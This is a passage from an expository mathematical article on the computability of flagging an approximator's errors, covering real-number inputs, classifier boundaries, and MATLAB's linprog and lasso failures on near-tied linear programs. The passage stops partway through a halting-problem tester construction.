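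Conversely, suppose an algorithm decides the question with the oracle's help. At stage t, we run it for at most t steps, replacing the oracle's answer about each program with "yes" if that program halts within t steps and "no" otherwise. We guess the run's result if it finishes and "no" if it doesn't. With the real oracle, the algorithm makes only finitely many queries before it finishes. Once t is large enough, the replacement answers to those queries are all correct and the run finishes within t steps, so every guess from then on is correct.

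Knowing in advance how often a flag can change its verdict can help a user tell when the verdict is final. If the limit is one change, the verdict is certain once the flag has made that change, but until then the user still has to wait. Putnam shows that a fixed limit on the number of changes, the same for all inputs, is possible exactly for sets built from finitely many semi-decidable sets with "and", "or" and "not". The success set of the split approximator is of this form. Without a fixed limit, a user may never learn that any verdict is final. If an algorithm could compute, for each input, a stage after which the verdict no longer changes, it would turn the limit flag into a two-sided flag.

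Some targets are too hard even for limit flags, including whether a program stops on every input. Suppose an algorithm's guesses about this question always settled on the right answer. We could then write a program q that, on input n, searches for a stage t ≥ n at which the guess about q is "no", and stops when it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also proves, allows q to refer to its own text in this way. If the guesses about q settle on "yes", there are no "no" guesses after some stage, so q runs forever on all large inputs and "yes" is wrong. If they settle on "no", q finds a suitable stage on every input and stops, so "no" is wrong. Therefore, for programs with unlimited memory, no approximator that answers "terminates" or "does not terminate" has a limit flag.

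## Real-number inputs and the trouble at decision boundaries

So far every input has been a finite string, which an algorithm can read to the end before it answers. Many inputs to learned models, such as a voltage, a distance or the brightness of a point in an image, are usually modelled as real numbers, whose decimal expansions can go on forever. An algorithm has to answer after reading only part of such an input. As a result, some approximators have no two-sided flag even though their targets are easy to compute.

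### How a machine reads a real number

A machine receives a real number x as a sequence of fractions q₁, q₂, q₃, … with |x − q_k| ≤ 2^(−k) for every k. The tenth fraction is within about 0.001 of x, and the twentieth within about a millionth. The number π could arrive as 3, 3.1, 3.14, … or as 3.5, 3.3, 3.2, …, and the machine has to answer correctly whichever sequence it gets.

A real number is *computable* if some program produces such a sequence for it. A function f on the real numbers is computable if some machine turns every such sequence for x into one for f(x). For example, a machine can output 3x to within 2^(−k) by reading x to within 2^(−k−2) and multiplying by 3. Boche and Pohl give the machine a program that produces the sequence for x, rather than the sequence itself, so their inputs are always computable numbers. The theorems below are also about computable inputs.

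Suppose a machine computes f, and we ask it for f(x) to within 1/4. It reads only finitely many fractions, say the first n, before it answers. If these are slightly more accurate than they need to be, they are also a valid start for every number y close enough to x. On such a y the machine could see the same n fractions and would then give the same output. So f(x) and f(y) both lie within 1/4 of that output, and they differ by at most 1/2. We can replace 1/4 by any other precision, so f is continuous: a small enough change in x changes f(x) as little as we like. (A machine that receives a program could also inspect its text. The proof is then longer, but computable functions are still continuous on the computable numbers.)

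A function that jumps is therefore not computable. This is a second reason, besides the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide whether a real number is zero. Given the sequence 0, 0, 0, …, such an algorithm would have to answer "yes" after reading some number n of fractions. But a sequence of fractions approximating 2^(−n) can start with the same n zeros, so the algorithm would wrongly answer "yes" for that number too.

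Boche and Pohl describe an algorithm, the *sign machine*, that reads the fractions one by one and reports "positive" as soon as q_k > 2^(−k) or "negative" as soon as q_k < −2^(−k). Its answer is never wrong, because x is at most 2^(−k) away from q_k. If x is not zero, the machine halts at the latest when 2^(−k) drops below |x|/2. For x = 0.001, eleven fractions are enough. If x is zero, neither condition ever holds and the machine runs forever. If zero is excluded from the inputs, the machine always halts, so the sign is a computable function on the non-zero numbers.

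### Classes that touch

A classifier assigns one of finitely many classes to each input. Boche and colleagues show that a classifier is computable exactly when every class is semi-decidable. Given a recogniser for each class, we can run them all in parallel and return the class whose recogniser halts.

A recogniser that halts on x has read only finitely many fractions, so it also halts on every permitted input close enough to x. Semi-decidable sets are therefore *open*, meaning that all permitted inputs close enough to a member are also members. An input on the border between two classes belongs to one of them, but inputs from the other lie arbitrarily close to it. The class it belongs to is therefore not open and has no recogniser.

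The result requires the border point between two classes to be a computable input in the domain. Boche and colleagues omit this condition when they say that a classifier is not computable if two of its classes are at distance zero from each other. The positive and negative numbers are a counterexample, because they are at distance zero and the sign machine separates them as long as zero is not a permitted input.

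Every computable classifier on an interval puts all inputs in one class. Suppose instead that an algorithm classifies every computable number from 0 to 1 and puts 0 and 1 in different classes. We can use it to classify the midpoint, keep a half whose endpoints are in different classes, and repeat. The halves shrink to a computable number c, with inputs from different classes arbitrarily close to it. But the algorithm classifies c after reading finitely many fractions that approximate it, so it must give the same class to every input close enough to c, which is a contradiction. Continuity alone would not prove the result, because a classifier that switches class at a non-computable number is continuous at every computable one.

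The same argument works along the line segment between any two inputs in a box, such as all images with pixel brightness between 0 and 255. It also applies to classifiers with an extra class for inputs that fit none of the others. In an example from Boche and colleagues, a classifier can separate two classes, (0, 1) and (2, 3), by comparing the input with 1.5. If we allow every real number as input and add the class "neither", the classifier is no longer computable.

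### Flagging an approximation to the sign function

With real outputs and a tolerance ε, a two-sided flag still exists exactly when the success set S is decidable, and a success recogniser exists exactly when S is semi-decidable. "Semi-decidable" here must mean that some machine halts on exactly the members of S. Boche and colleagues' formal definition requires only a computable function on some set containing S that equals 1 on S and 0 on the rest of that set. Every set meets this condition, since the containing set can be S itself and the function can be the constant 1. The description they add in terms of machines is the one to use.

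A two-sided flag is a classifier with the classes "right" and "wrong", so on an interval *g* has a two-sided flag only if it is right everywhere or wrong everywhere. As we saw, Boche and colleagues' corollary leaves out the case where *g* is wrong everywhere.

The corollary can also fail when errors come arbitrarily close to ε. According to the corollary, some approximator of f has a two-sided flag exactly when a computable function approximates f with all its errors below some bound smaller than ε. On the interval from −1 to 1, let f(x) = 1 − x for positive x, f(x) = −1 − x for negative x, and f(0) = 0. With tolerance 1, the approximator g = 0 is right everywhere, so a flag that always returns "right" is correct. But f jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1 at zero, so no continuous function, and therefore no computable one, has all its errors below a bound smaller than 1.

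Success recognisers exist more often. Boche and colleagues take the sign function as f and approximate it by g(x) = (2/π) arctan x, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. For positive x, the error is 1 − (2/π) arctan x. This is below ε exactly when

x > x₀ = tan(π(1 − ε)/2).

For a tolerance of 0.1, x₀ is the tangent of 81°, about 6.31. By symmetry, g is also right for x < −6.31. The success recogniser runs the sign machine on |x| − x₀ and halts if it reports "positive". A steeper curve is right on more inputs:

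| Tolerance | (2/π) arctan x is right beyond | (2/π) arctan 1000x is right beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.001 |
| 0.1 | ±6.31 | ±0.00631 |
| 0.01 | ±63.7 | ±0.0637 |

We can make the middle region as narrow as we like, but we can't remove it. If an approximator's errors were all below ε, then by continuity its value at zero would be within ε of both −1 and 1, which is impossible for ε < 1.

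The sign of zero is usually defined as 0, and arctan 0 is also 0, so g is exactly right there. This adds an isolated point to the success set, so the set is not open and has no recogniser. We can repair the example by setting f(0) = 1, which makes the error at zero 1.

With this change, the machine can also output "wrong" when |x| − x₀ is negative. It then gives a correct verdict on every input except x₀ and −x₀, where the error equals the tolerance and the machine runs forever. So this approximator has an almost complete flag, even though the function it approximates is non-computable. The function is non-computable because it jumps at zero, but the flag works there.

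### A computable target without a flag

The same failure can occur when f is computable. Let f(x) = x, let g always return 0, and let the tolerance be 1. Then g is right exactly when x lies strictly between −1 and 1. It is right on some inputs and wrong on others, so it has no two-sided flag, which would have to distinguish the number 1 from numbers just below it.

Boche and colleagues remarked in 2024, and again in the 2025 journal version, that if f is computable, one can construct a two-sided flag for any tolerance. This holds for discrete inputs and outputs, where an algorithm can compare two values exactly. With real inputs from an interval, it fails for every computable g that is right on some inputs and wrong on others.

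When f and g are both computable, a success recogniser still exists. It computes the error with increasing precision and halts once the error is certainly below ε. A failure recogniser can't also exist unless g is always right or always wrong, since the two together would give a two-sided flag. If the definition of a right answer used "≤" instead of "<", so that an error of exactly ε counted as right, there would be a failure recogniser and, with the same exception, no success recogniser.

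### Two tolerances with a gap between them

We can get a flag that always halts by using two tolerances, ε₁ < ε₂. The flag must return "right" if the error is below ε₁ and "wrong" if it is at least ε₂, and may return either in between.

When f and g are computable, such a flag is easy to build. It computes the error to within (ε₂ − ε₁)/2 as a fraction e, then returns "right" if e is below the midpoint (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 and "wrong" otherwise. Comparing two fractions always takes finitely many steps. For f(x) = x and g = 0 with tolerances 0.9 and 1.1, the flag reads x to within 0.1 and checks whether the absolute value of the result is below 1.

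If the input is exactly 1, the flag may read 0.95 and return "right", or read 1.05 and return "wrong". Its output depends on the sequence of fractions as well as on x, so it is not a function of x, and the theorem about classifiers on an interval does not apply. The flag solves a *multi-valued problem*, which is a problem with more than one acceptable answer.

If a user needs errors below 1, we can set ε₂ = 1 and ε₁ = 0.99. An answer of "right" then guarantees the required accuracy, and false alarms occur only for errors between 0.99 and 1. A smaller gap means fewer false alarms, but the flag has to read the input more precisely.

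The method can even work when f is not computable. If f is the sign function and the approximator is the arctangent, with tolerances 0.1 and 0.2, the thresholds are about 6.31 and 3.08. The flag returns "right" once it confirms that |x| > 3.08 and "wrong" once it confirms that |x| < 6.31. Every x meets at least one of these conditions, so the flag always halts.

It does not work for every approximator of the sign function. If g always returns 1, the error is 0 for x ≥ 0 and 2 for x < 0. With the same tolerances, no input has an error in the gap, so the flag would have to separate the negative numbers from the rest, which no algorithm can do. The arctangent avoids this problem because its error is large on both sides of the jump and then shrinks gradually.

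A gap also doesn't help if the target encodes an undecidable question. The halting function is 1 at n if program n halts and 0 otherwise. Joining its values by straight lines gives a function f that is continuous but not computable. If g = 0 and the tolerances are 1/4 and 3/4, a flag would solve the halting problem, because the error at each whole number n is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

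Boche and colleagues also mention relaxing the requirement to *recursive approximability*, where the algorithm always halts but may give wrong verdicts on a set of inputs whose total size is as small as we choose. For f(x) = x and g = 0, it can read x to within δ and compare the absolute value with 1. Only inputs within δ of 1 or −1 can get a wrong verdict, and they have a total length of at most 4δ. This keeps the sharp tolerance but, unlike the flag with two tolerances, gives no guarantee for each input. Rounding all inputs to a finite grid also avoids the boundary problem, but it changes the question.

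### Derivatives and waves

The function built from the halting problem is artificial, but Boche and Pohl find similar difficulties in calculus. No one-sided test detects when the slope of a computable function at 0 is computable, and none detects when it is non-computable. The slope can be non-computable because a function can be steep at a point while all its values stay small.

Boche and Pohl construct an example from functions p₁, p₂, p₃, …, each a sum of sine waves. Every p_k has slope 1 at zero, but its height shrinks towards zero as k grows. Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be a list, produced by an algorithm without repetitions, of the numbers of all halting programs, and let

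u(t) = 2^(−a₁) p₁(t) + 2^(−a₂) p₂(t) + 2^(−a₃) p₃(t) + …

The later terms barely affect the value of u, so we can compute u to any precision from finitely many terms. But they can greatly affect the slope at zero, which is 2^(−a₁) + 2^(−a₂) + 2^(−a₃) + …. If we could compute this sum, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n halts, we would add up terms until the rest came to less than 2^(−n). After that, n could no longer appear in the list, so program n halts exactly when n has already appeared.

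The program for u lacks information about how quickly the slope changes. If we also knew a bound M on the absolute value of the second derivative, then (u(h) − u(0))/h would be within Mh/2 of the slope at 0, and we could compute that slope.

An upper bound on the steepness of u is often enough. Boche and Pohl note that some proposed quantum algorithms for attacking cryptosystems need the maximum steepness as an input. They fix a function u whose maximum steepness is not computable and show that no machine, even one designed for this particular u, halts on exactly the numbers λ above that maximum. An algorithm can approach the maximum from below by smoothing u less and less. A machine that recognised all upper bounds would let us approach it from above as well, and the two sequences together would make the maximum computable.

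The approach from below gives a recogniser for numbers too small to be upper bounds. So the approximator that answers "yes, λ is an upper bound" for every λ has a failure recogniser but no success recogniser. We can still certify some bounds by hand. In the example above, the steepness of u never exceeds 1, so every λ above 1 is an upper bound.

Boche and Pohl extend the result on slopes to waves in three-dimensional space. Suppose a wave starts at rest, moves at speed 1, and has an initial height q(r) that depends only on the distance r from the origin. At time t, its height at the origin is q(t) + t·q′(t). At time 2π, this height is computable exactly when the slope q′(2π) is. So no machine halts on exactly those q for which the height is computable, and no machine halts on exactly those for which it isn't.

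*Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2026) studies a problem that includes finding the steady temperature inside a disc from the temperature along its edge. It shows that the solution need not be computable even if the edge temperatures are.

### Questions about the classifier alone

An algorithm can do more if we ask only how a classifier behaves, not whether it is right. In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues work out which questions about behavior an algorithm can answer. Their classifiers may run forever on some inputs, which counts as giving no answer. This allows a computable classifier to assign different classes to different points in an interval. Two examples are the sign machine and a neural network that computes a score for each class and answers only when one score exceeds a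 threshold of at least 0.5.

For a suitable region A, such as a closed box, an algorithm can confirm that the classifier assigns class n somewhere in A. It runs the classifier in parallel on more and more points of A until one gets class n. An algorithm can also confirm that every point of A gets class n. It looks for finitely many small balls that together cover A. On each ball, the classifier must return n after reading only approximations that all points in the ball share. Such a cover exists if A is closed and bounded and every point of A gets class n.

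Crook and colleagues apply this to *adversarial examples*, inputs whose class changes when they are altered slightly. Their test takes an input x and a distance r. It returns "yes" if all points up to distance r from x get the same class, and "no" if a point closer than r gets a different class from x. Otherwise it runs forever. For the sign machine and x = 0.3, it returns "yes" for r = 0.2 and "no" for r = 0.4. For r = 0.3 it never halts, because the point 0, which has no class, is exactly 0.3 away from x.

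They suggest that a self-driving car could run the test to check whether its classifier is reliable on the current input. But a "yes" shows only that the classifier gives nearby inputs the same class. A classifier that answers "positive" for every real number passes the test everywhere, yet is wrong on every negative number. If we know that the correct class doesn't change within distance r of x, a "no" means that the classifier is wrong somewhere within that distance, though not necessarily at x.

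Crook and colleagues note that some of these questions have algorithms that always answer yes or no if the network is built from piecewise linear functions and the inputs are described by exact formulas with addition, multiplication and "≤". This doesn't contradict the result about zero, because the algorithm gets exact descriptions of the numbers instead of approximations. However, the general method is far too slow to be practical, and measurements don't come with exact formulas.

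### Do machines know when they don't know?

Kahneman and Abbeel envisioned algorithms that would recognise when to ask a person for help. Boche and colleagues concluded in the 2024 version of their paper that such algorithms "can not be realized on digital hardware". In the more cautious 2025 version, they write that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for help where computability limits its performance, and that it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice.

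Boche and Pohl also say that their results answer two of Kahneman's questions: whether a machine can recognise a problem that only a person can solve, and which problems people can solve but machines can't. Their theorems establish what machines can't do, but the proofs don't show that a person could do it.

The theorems also allow a machine that sometimes flags inputs unnecessarily. For the arctangent approximator with tolerance 0.1, where x₀ is about 6.314, suppose the machine reads x to within 0.001 and flags it unless the reading's absolute value is more than x₀ + 0.001. This machine halts on every input and flags all those where the approximator is wrong. The only inputs it flags unnecessarily have absolute values between x₀ and x₀ + 0.002.

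This works because we know where the arctangent is inaccurate. For the function built from the halting problem, with g = 0 and tolerance 1/2, a machine that always halts and flags every error must also flag infinitely many whole numbers where g is within tolerance. If there were only finitely many, we could store them in a list of exceptions and again solve the halting problem.

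## Optimisation solvers: when the flag is harder to compute than the answer

When two diets are equally cheap, a program that looks for a cheapest diet may return either. Optimisation problems often have several right answers. For a yes/no question on discrete inputs, anyone who can compute the right answers can flag wrong ones by comparing the approximator's answers with them. This comparison can fail when a question has several right answers, because an answer that differs from a known right answer may also be right.

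### Linear programs and the lasso

A *linear program* is the problem of finding nonnegative numbers x₁, …, x_N that satisfy some linear equations and make a weighted sum, the *objective*, as small as possible. Any such choice of numbers is a *minimiser*. In the diet example, the numbers are amounts of food, the equations fix the nutrients, and the objective is the price.

The *lasso* is a method for fitting a statistical model. Given observations y and a matrix A whose columns are possible predictors, it looks for coefficients x that minimise

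‖Ax − y‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |x_N|).

The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalises large coefficients, and in practice it sets many of them to exactly zero. Someone who uses the lasso to find out which of a thousand genes are linked to a disease wants the minimiser itself, because they read the answer from which coefficients are non-zero.

An approximator g for a multi-valued problem is right on an input if its output is within the tolerance of at least one correct answer. It has *K correct digits* if its output is within 10^(−K) of the nearest minimiser.

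### Two foods at the same price

In *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, the mathematicians Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić test software on a linear program with two variables:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

We can read this as a choice between two foods that cost 1 per kilogram. The first contains one unit of a nutrient per kilogram, the second contains 1 − δ units, and we need exactly one unit. The constraint gives x₁ = 1 − (1 − δ)x₂, so the total cost is

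x₁ + x₂ = 1 + δx₂.

For every positive δ, however small, the cost is lowest when x₂ = 0, so the only minimiser is (1, 0). If δ = 0, the cost is always 1, so every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a minimiser. If δ is slightly negative, the second food is better and the only minimiser is close to (0, 1). So the minimiser jumps by about √2 ≈ 1.41 as δ passes through zero, while the lowest cost hardly changes.

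### What MATLAB returned

MATLAB's command for linear programs, `linprog`, offered three algorithms at the time of the tests. It also returns an exit flag, where 1 means success. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić ran all three algorithms with their default settings and measured the distance from the output to (1, 0):

| δ | Error of dual-simplex (default) and interior-point | Error of legacy interior-point | Exit flag |
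|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−15) | 0 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 2^(−20) | 0 | 0.0000007 | 1 |
| 2^(−24) | 0 | 0.00000007 | 1 |
| 2^(−26) | 1.4 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2^(−28) | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2^(−30) | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1 |

The flag indicated success in every case. Two of the algorithms must have returned a diet consisting almost entirely of the wrong food, because an error of 1.4 is about the largest possible for a point that satisfies the constraints. The legacy algorithm drifted towards an even mixture, which is 0.71 away from (1, 0).

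Inexact data can't explain these errors, because MATLAB stores a number like 1 − 2^(−30) exactly. A program using exact fractions would find the right corner. The tests therefore show a weakness of this software, and the impossibility theorem below needs a separate argument.

The lasso test used three observations and two predictors. One predictor matches the data perfectly and the other almost does, with a correlation of about 1 − 3δ² between them. The correct solution uses only the perfect one. MATLAB's `lasso` command has no exit flag, but it can issue a warning. The test covered the default settings, a much stricter tolerance of 2^(−52), and the strict tolerance with the iteration limit raised to 2^52:

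| δ | Default settings | Strict tolerance | Strict tolerance and huge iteration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−7) | error 0.68, no warning | correct | correct |
| 2^(−15) | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17, warning | correct after 23 minutes |
| 2^(−20) to 2^(−26) | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17, warning | no output after 12 hours |
| 2^(−28) and 2^(−30) | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17, no warning |

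The solver returned wrong answers in under 0.01 seconds with the default settings, and in about a third of a second when it also issued a warning. With the strict tolerance, the warnings were useful for moderately small δ but disappeared for smaller values, probably because of rounding. When δ ≤ 2^(−28), standard floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − 3δ² to exactly 1. The solver can then no longer distinguish the two predictors, and it stops almost immediately without a warning.

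Such failures also occur on random inputs. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić generated problems with a single equation and N random coefficients, running 1,200 trials for each setting. With coefficients drawn uniformly from an interval, the solver spgl1 found two correct digits less and less often as N grew. They state that their methods show that spgl1's success rate tends to zero, but leave the proof for another paper. The two-food example suggests why. With one equation, the optimal solution uses only the coefficient of largest absolute value, and the two largest of many numbers drawn from the same interval are often nearly equal.

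### Approximate data and Smale's ninth problem

The paper's title refers to the mathematician Steve Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. His ninth problem is to give an efficient algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution and, if so, finds one. In the extended version, the algorithm reads each coefficient as a sequence of fractions, like the real-number inputs above, and must produce K correct digits.

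A slight generalisation of the two-food program shows why this can be impossible. Consider all programs of the form

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to ax₁ + bx₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0,

where the larger of a and b is 1 and the other is at least 1/2. Let P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1). If a > b, the only minimiser is P. If b > a, it is Q. If a = b = 1, which we can call the *tie*, every point on the segment from P to Q is a minimiser.

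Suppose an algorithm always produced one correct digit. At the tie, it might read the fraction 1 every time for both coefficients. It would return a point p after reading some number n of fractions for each. But the program with a = 1 and b = 1 − 2^(−n) can start with the same n fractions for each coefficient, and so can the one with a = 1 − 2^(−n) and b = 1. The algorithm would return p for those too, so p would have to lie within 0.1 of both P and Q. This is impossible because P and Q are 1.41 apart.

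Randomness helps a little. An algorithm that tosses a coin and returns P or Q is right with probability at least 1/2 on every input. If the algorithm is also allowed to run forever, it can choose with equal probability between returning P, returning Q, and reading a and b until it has determined which is larger. It is then right with probability 2/3 on every input, including the tie, where the third option never halts. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* proves that 1/2 and 2/3 are the best possible guarantees for the classes it constructs.

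The difficulty also depends on how many correct digits are required. For every K above 2, the paper constructs a class of inputs on which no algorithm always gets K correct digits. Some algorithm always gets K − 1, but no time limit is long enough for all inputs, even those of one fixed size. An algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with input size always gets K − 2.

### A flag with a correct solution to hand

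No solver is right on the whole class, and Theorem 5.1 of *The extended Smale's 9th problem* shows that no algorithm can flag the inputs where a given solver is wrong, even an algorithm that receives a correct solution along with the input. The paper models this help as an *exact solution oracle* of precision ω, which supplies a point within ω of some minimiser.

The theorem covers linear programs, two forms of the lasso, and *basis pursuit*, which looks for the smallest coefficients that fit the data to within a given error. For any K, any α and ω with 0 < α ≤ ω < 10^(−K), and any numbers of equations m and variables N with N > m ≥ 4, it gives a single class of inputs. A solver is *plausible* if each of its outputs lies within α of a correct answer to some input in the class. For every plausible solver, no algorithm that reads approximate data can decide on every input in the class whether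 the solver has K correct digits, even with the oracle. A randomised flag can't be right with probability above 1/2 on every input, even if it may run forever.

The programs with P and Q illustrate the proof. Together, their correct answers fill the segment from P to Q, so a plausible solver always returns a point within α of that segment.

1. At the tie, every point on the segment is correct, so the solver is right there whatever it returns.
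2. Let p be its output when it reads only the fraction 1. Inputs very close to the tie, on either side, can start with the same fractions and therefore also lead to p. On one side the only correct answer is P and on the other it is Q. The point p is at least 0.7 away from one of them, say P, so the solver is wrong on inputs with a > b that are as close to the tie as we like.
3. At the tie, the flag must return "right" after reading finitely many fractions. On a nearby input with a > b that starts with the same fractions, it must return "wrong".
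4. The oracle could tell these inputs apart only by supplying different solutions. But P is correct on both, and the oracle may supply P both times. The flag then receives the same information and returns the same verdict, which is wrong on one of them.

If the oracle always supplied the midpoint of the segment at the tie, the flag could detect the tie. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the flag to work with whichever correct solution the oracle supplies.

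Comparing the solver's output with the oracle's solution can still confirm that the solver is right, if the two are close enough. If they are far apart, the solver may be wrong or may have found a different minimiser. Telling these cases apart requires deciding whether a equals b, which no algorithm can do from approximations. Using two tolerances with a gap between them doesn't help either, because the error jumps from less than α at the tie to at least 0.7 right next to it.

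The limit of 1/2 for randomised flags follows in the same way. Suppose a flag returns "right" at the tie with probability above 1/2. Then, for some n, it does so with probability above 1/2 after reading at most n fractions for each coefficient. It also returns "right" with probability above 1/2 on a nearby input that starts with these fractions, where the solver is wrong. A coin toss achieves 1/2, so no randomised flag can do better than guessing.

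The argument requires only that the two corners be more than 2 · 10^(−K) apart. In the paper's own classes they are only a few times 10^(−K) apart, and for linear programs the additional equations and variables are mostly padding.

### Plausible outputs and condition numbers

Without the plausibility condition, a solver could return (5, 5) whenever its confidence was low. A flagging algorithm would then only need to check for that output, much as a syntax checker can flag the errors of the approximator that always answers "not a valid program".

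Flagging can be possible even when every output is plausible, meaning correct for some input in the class but not necessarily the one at hand. For example, suppose the target is 2 at 0 and encodes the halting problem elsewhere. An approximator that always answers 2 is plausible and still has a two-sided flag. The theorem also depends on how the class is built. Inputs with very different answers come arbitrarily close to a single input, and every answer in the class is close to one that is correct at or right next to that input.

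The inputs in Theorem 5.1 have small *condition numbers*, which measure how badly small changes in the data can affect a calculation. Numerical analysts usually attribute failures like these to large ones. The condition number of the matrix AAᵀ is at most 3.2. A second condition number, which is large when a small change could leave the problem without any solution, is at most 4 where it applies. The condition number of the solution map, which measures how fast the solution changes as the data change, is at most 179. The entries of A and y are at most 2 in absolute value.

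This condition number is bounded by 179 despite the jump from P to Q because it compares only the nearest members of two sets of solutions. P and Q are both solutions at the tie, so the distance from there to the solutions on either side is zero. At any other input, a small enough change doesn't reach the tie, so it causes no jump. A different condition number in the paper measures how close an input is to one with several minimisers, and it is infinite at the tie. If we knew that a and b always differed by at least 0.001, the flag would be easy to compute. We would read both to within 0.0001, find which was larger, and compare the solver's output with the only correct answer.

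### Why the flag is strictly harder

For yes/no questions on discrete inputs, a two-sided flag exists if and only if the target is computable. For the optimisation problems in Theorem 5.1, only one direction of this equivalence holds.

If we have a two-sided flag for a plausible solver on the programs with P and Q, we can compute a correct solution to every input. We run the solver and apply the flag to the result. If the flag returns "right", we output the solver's answer. If it returns "wrong", the input can't be the tie, because a plausible solver is always right there. So a and b differ, and we read more fractions until they show which is larger, then output P or Q accordingly. This procedure always halts, and *The extended Smale's 9th problem* uses it for its own classes.

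In the other direction, even an algorithm with an oracle for correct solutions cannot compute the flag. In this sense, the flag is strictly harder to compute than the answer. The comparison is about what we could compute if we were given one of them, since neither can be computed from approximate data alone.

The oracle does help on some other inputs. For linear programs and basis pursuit, the paper gives a class on which no algorithm computes the flag from the data alone, but a simple one does so with the oracle. A simplified version is

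minimise x subject to ax = a and x ≥ 0,

where a is at least 0 and less than 1/2. If a is positive, the answer is 1. If a = 0, the constraint holds for every x, so the answer is 0. Without help, a flag would have to distinguish a = 0 from tiny positive values of a. With help, it only has to check whether the oracle's point is near 0 or near 1. This identifies the single correct answer, and the flag can compare the solver's output with it.

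A single correct answer is not always enough, because the solver's error may equal the tolerance. The simplified example avoids this problem because it has only two possible answers and the oracle identifies the correct one.

A one-sided flag can still be computable. On the programs with P and Q, a plausible solver whose outputs are exact fractions has a failure recogniser. The recogniser reads a and b until it has determined which is larger, compares the solver's output with P or Q, and halts if the output is wrong. At the tie it runs forever, which is correct because the solver is right there. There is no success recogniser, because it would have to halt at the tie and would then also halt on a nearby input where the solver is wrong.

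### Is the exit flag about the cost or the minimiser?

One can object that `linprog` did nothing wrong in these tests. Perhaps its flag only promises a nearly optimal objective, not a point close to the minimiser. In the two-food program, a diet that contains an amount s of the second food costs δs more than necessary and lies about 1.41s away from (1, 0). So an extra cost of η corresponds to a distance of about

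1.41 · η / δ.

When δ = 2^(−26), or about 1.5 · 10^(−8), an output whose objective value is 10^(−8) above the optimum can have an error of 0.95. If the outputs satisfied the constraint, the worst objective value among them was only about 1.5 · 10^(−8) above the optimum.

A solver can verify such a cost without knowing the minimiser. Let z be a price for one unit of the nutrient at which neither food is worth more than it costs, so z ≤ 1 and (1 − δ)z ≤ 1. Every permitted diet then satisfies

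x₁ + x₂ ≥ z(x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂) = z.

The price z = 1 meets both conditions, which proves that no diet costs less than 1. Prices that meet both conditions are called *dual feasible*. The matching price for a diet of only the second food is 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds the limit of 1 by about δ.

The solver, MathWorks' *linprog*, applies an optimality tolerance to dual feasibility, and its documentation gives a default of 10^(−7) for the dual-simplex algorithm. When δ = 2^(−26), the wrong diet violates dual feasibility by about 1.5 · 10^(−8), which is within the tolerance, so the solver can accept it. But the tolerance doesn't explain why the errors began at this δ. At δ = 2^(−24), the violation would be about 6 · 10^(−8), which is also within the tolerance, yet the solver returned the right corner.

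According to MathWorks' *first order optimality measure*, solvers typically stop once a measure of optimality falls below the tolerance. For `fsolve`, which solves equations, MathWorks explains that a flag of 1 means the function is nearly zero at the returned point. This also does not directly measure the distance to a true solution.

The objection is largely right about what the software checks, but the documentation gives users a stronger assurance. It defines flag 1 as "Function converged to a solution x", and a comment on one example says that the flag "indicates that the solution is reliable". A user who reads that would hardly expect the solver to return a diet made of the wrong food. The newer edition of MathWorks' *linprog* keeps the second phrase, but the default algorithm has changed, so the results for the old default may not apply to current versions.

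The theorem is unaffected, because it defines success as closeness to a minimiser. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* acknowledges the distinction and argues that in fields such as statistics and imaging, people want the minimiser. Both corners are equally good for someone buying food, but they are opposite findings for someone who wants to know which of two genes matters.

With measured data, however, even the geneticist may have little use for the exact minimiser. If two predictors differ by one part in a hundred million, measurement error will usually determine which one the lasso selects. A warning that two very different solutions fit almost equally well would be more useful, and an algorithm can give one. On the programs with P and Q, it can read a and b to within 10^(−6) and check the solver's output if the readings differ by more than 2 · 10^(−6). Otherwise it reports a possible tie,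 which happens only when a and b are within 4 · 10^(−6) of each other. The algorithm always halts and never gives a wrong verdict.

### Where the calculations succeed anyway

The proof of *Kepler's conjecture*, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres, relied on more than fifty thousand linear programs with approximate data. For each program, the question was whether some permitted point has an objective value, cut off after six decimal places, of at most a given number M. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that no algorithm can decide all questions of this form. The questions in the Kepler proof were easier because each program had a permitted point with an objective value strictly below M, so good enough approximations could confirm the answer.

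They also study basis pursuit on matrices with a property that, in many applications, random matrices have with high probability. This property ensures that basis pursuit can recover a solution with few non-zero entries from noisy data. If the method allows a misfit of up to η, no algorithm can guarantee an error much smaller than η/2 on all these inputs, but a fast algorithm can guarantee an error proportional to η if η is small enough. They consider this loss acceptable because noise of this size usually causes an error proportional to η anyway. But with the parameters in the theorem, the guaranteed error is more than 240η, so the result leaves open whether an algorithm can guarantee errors between these bounds. At the guaranteed accuracy, the algorithm is right on every input in the class, so a flag that always returns "right" is correct.

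## How much a never-wrong algorithm can answer

When no algorithm can flag every error, we can still use a never-wrong algorithm. How many inputs it can answer depends on the problem and, to a surprising degree, on how we encode the inputs. Most results concern the halting problem for programs that need no input. A *tester* is a never-wrong algorithm for this problem. Given a program, it returns "halts", "runs forever" or "I don't know", or it never finishes.

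### A program that the tester cannot judge

Let T be any tester. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program q that uses its own text and does the following:

1. It runs T on q.
2. If T returns "runs forever", q halts.
3. If T returns "halts" or "I don't know", q goes into an infinite loop.

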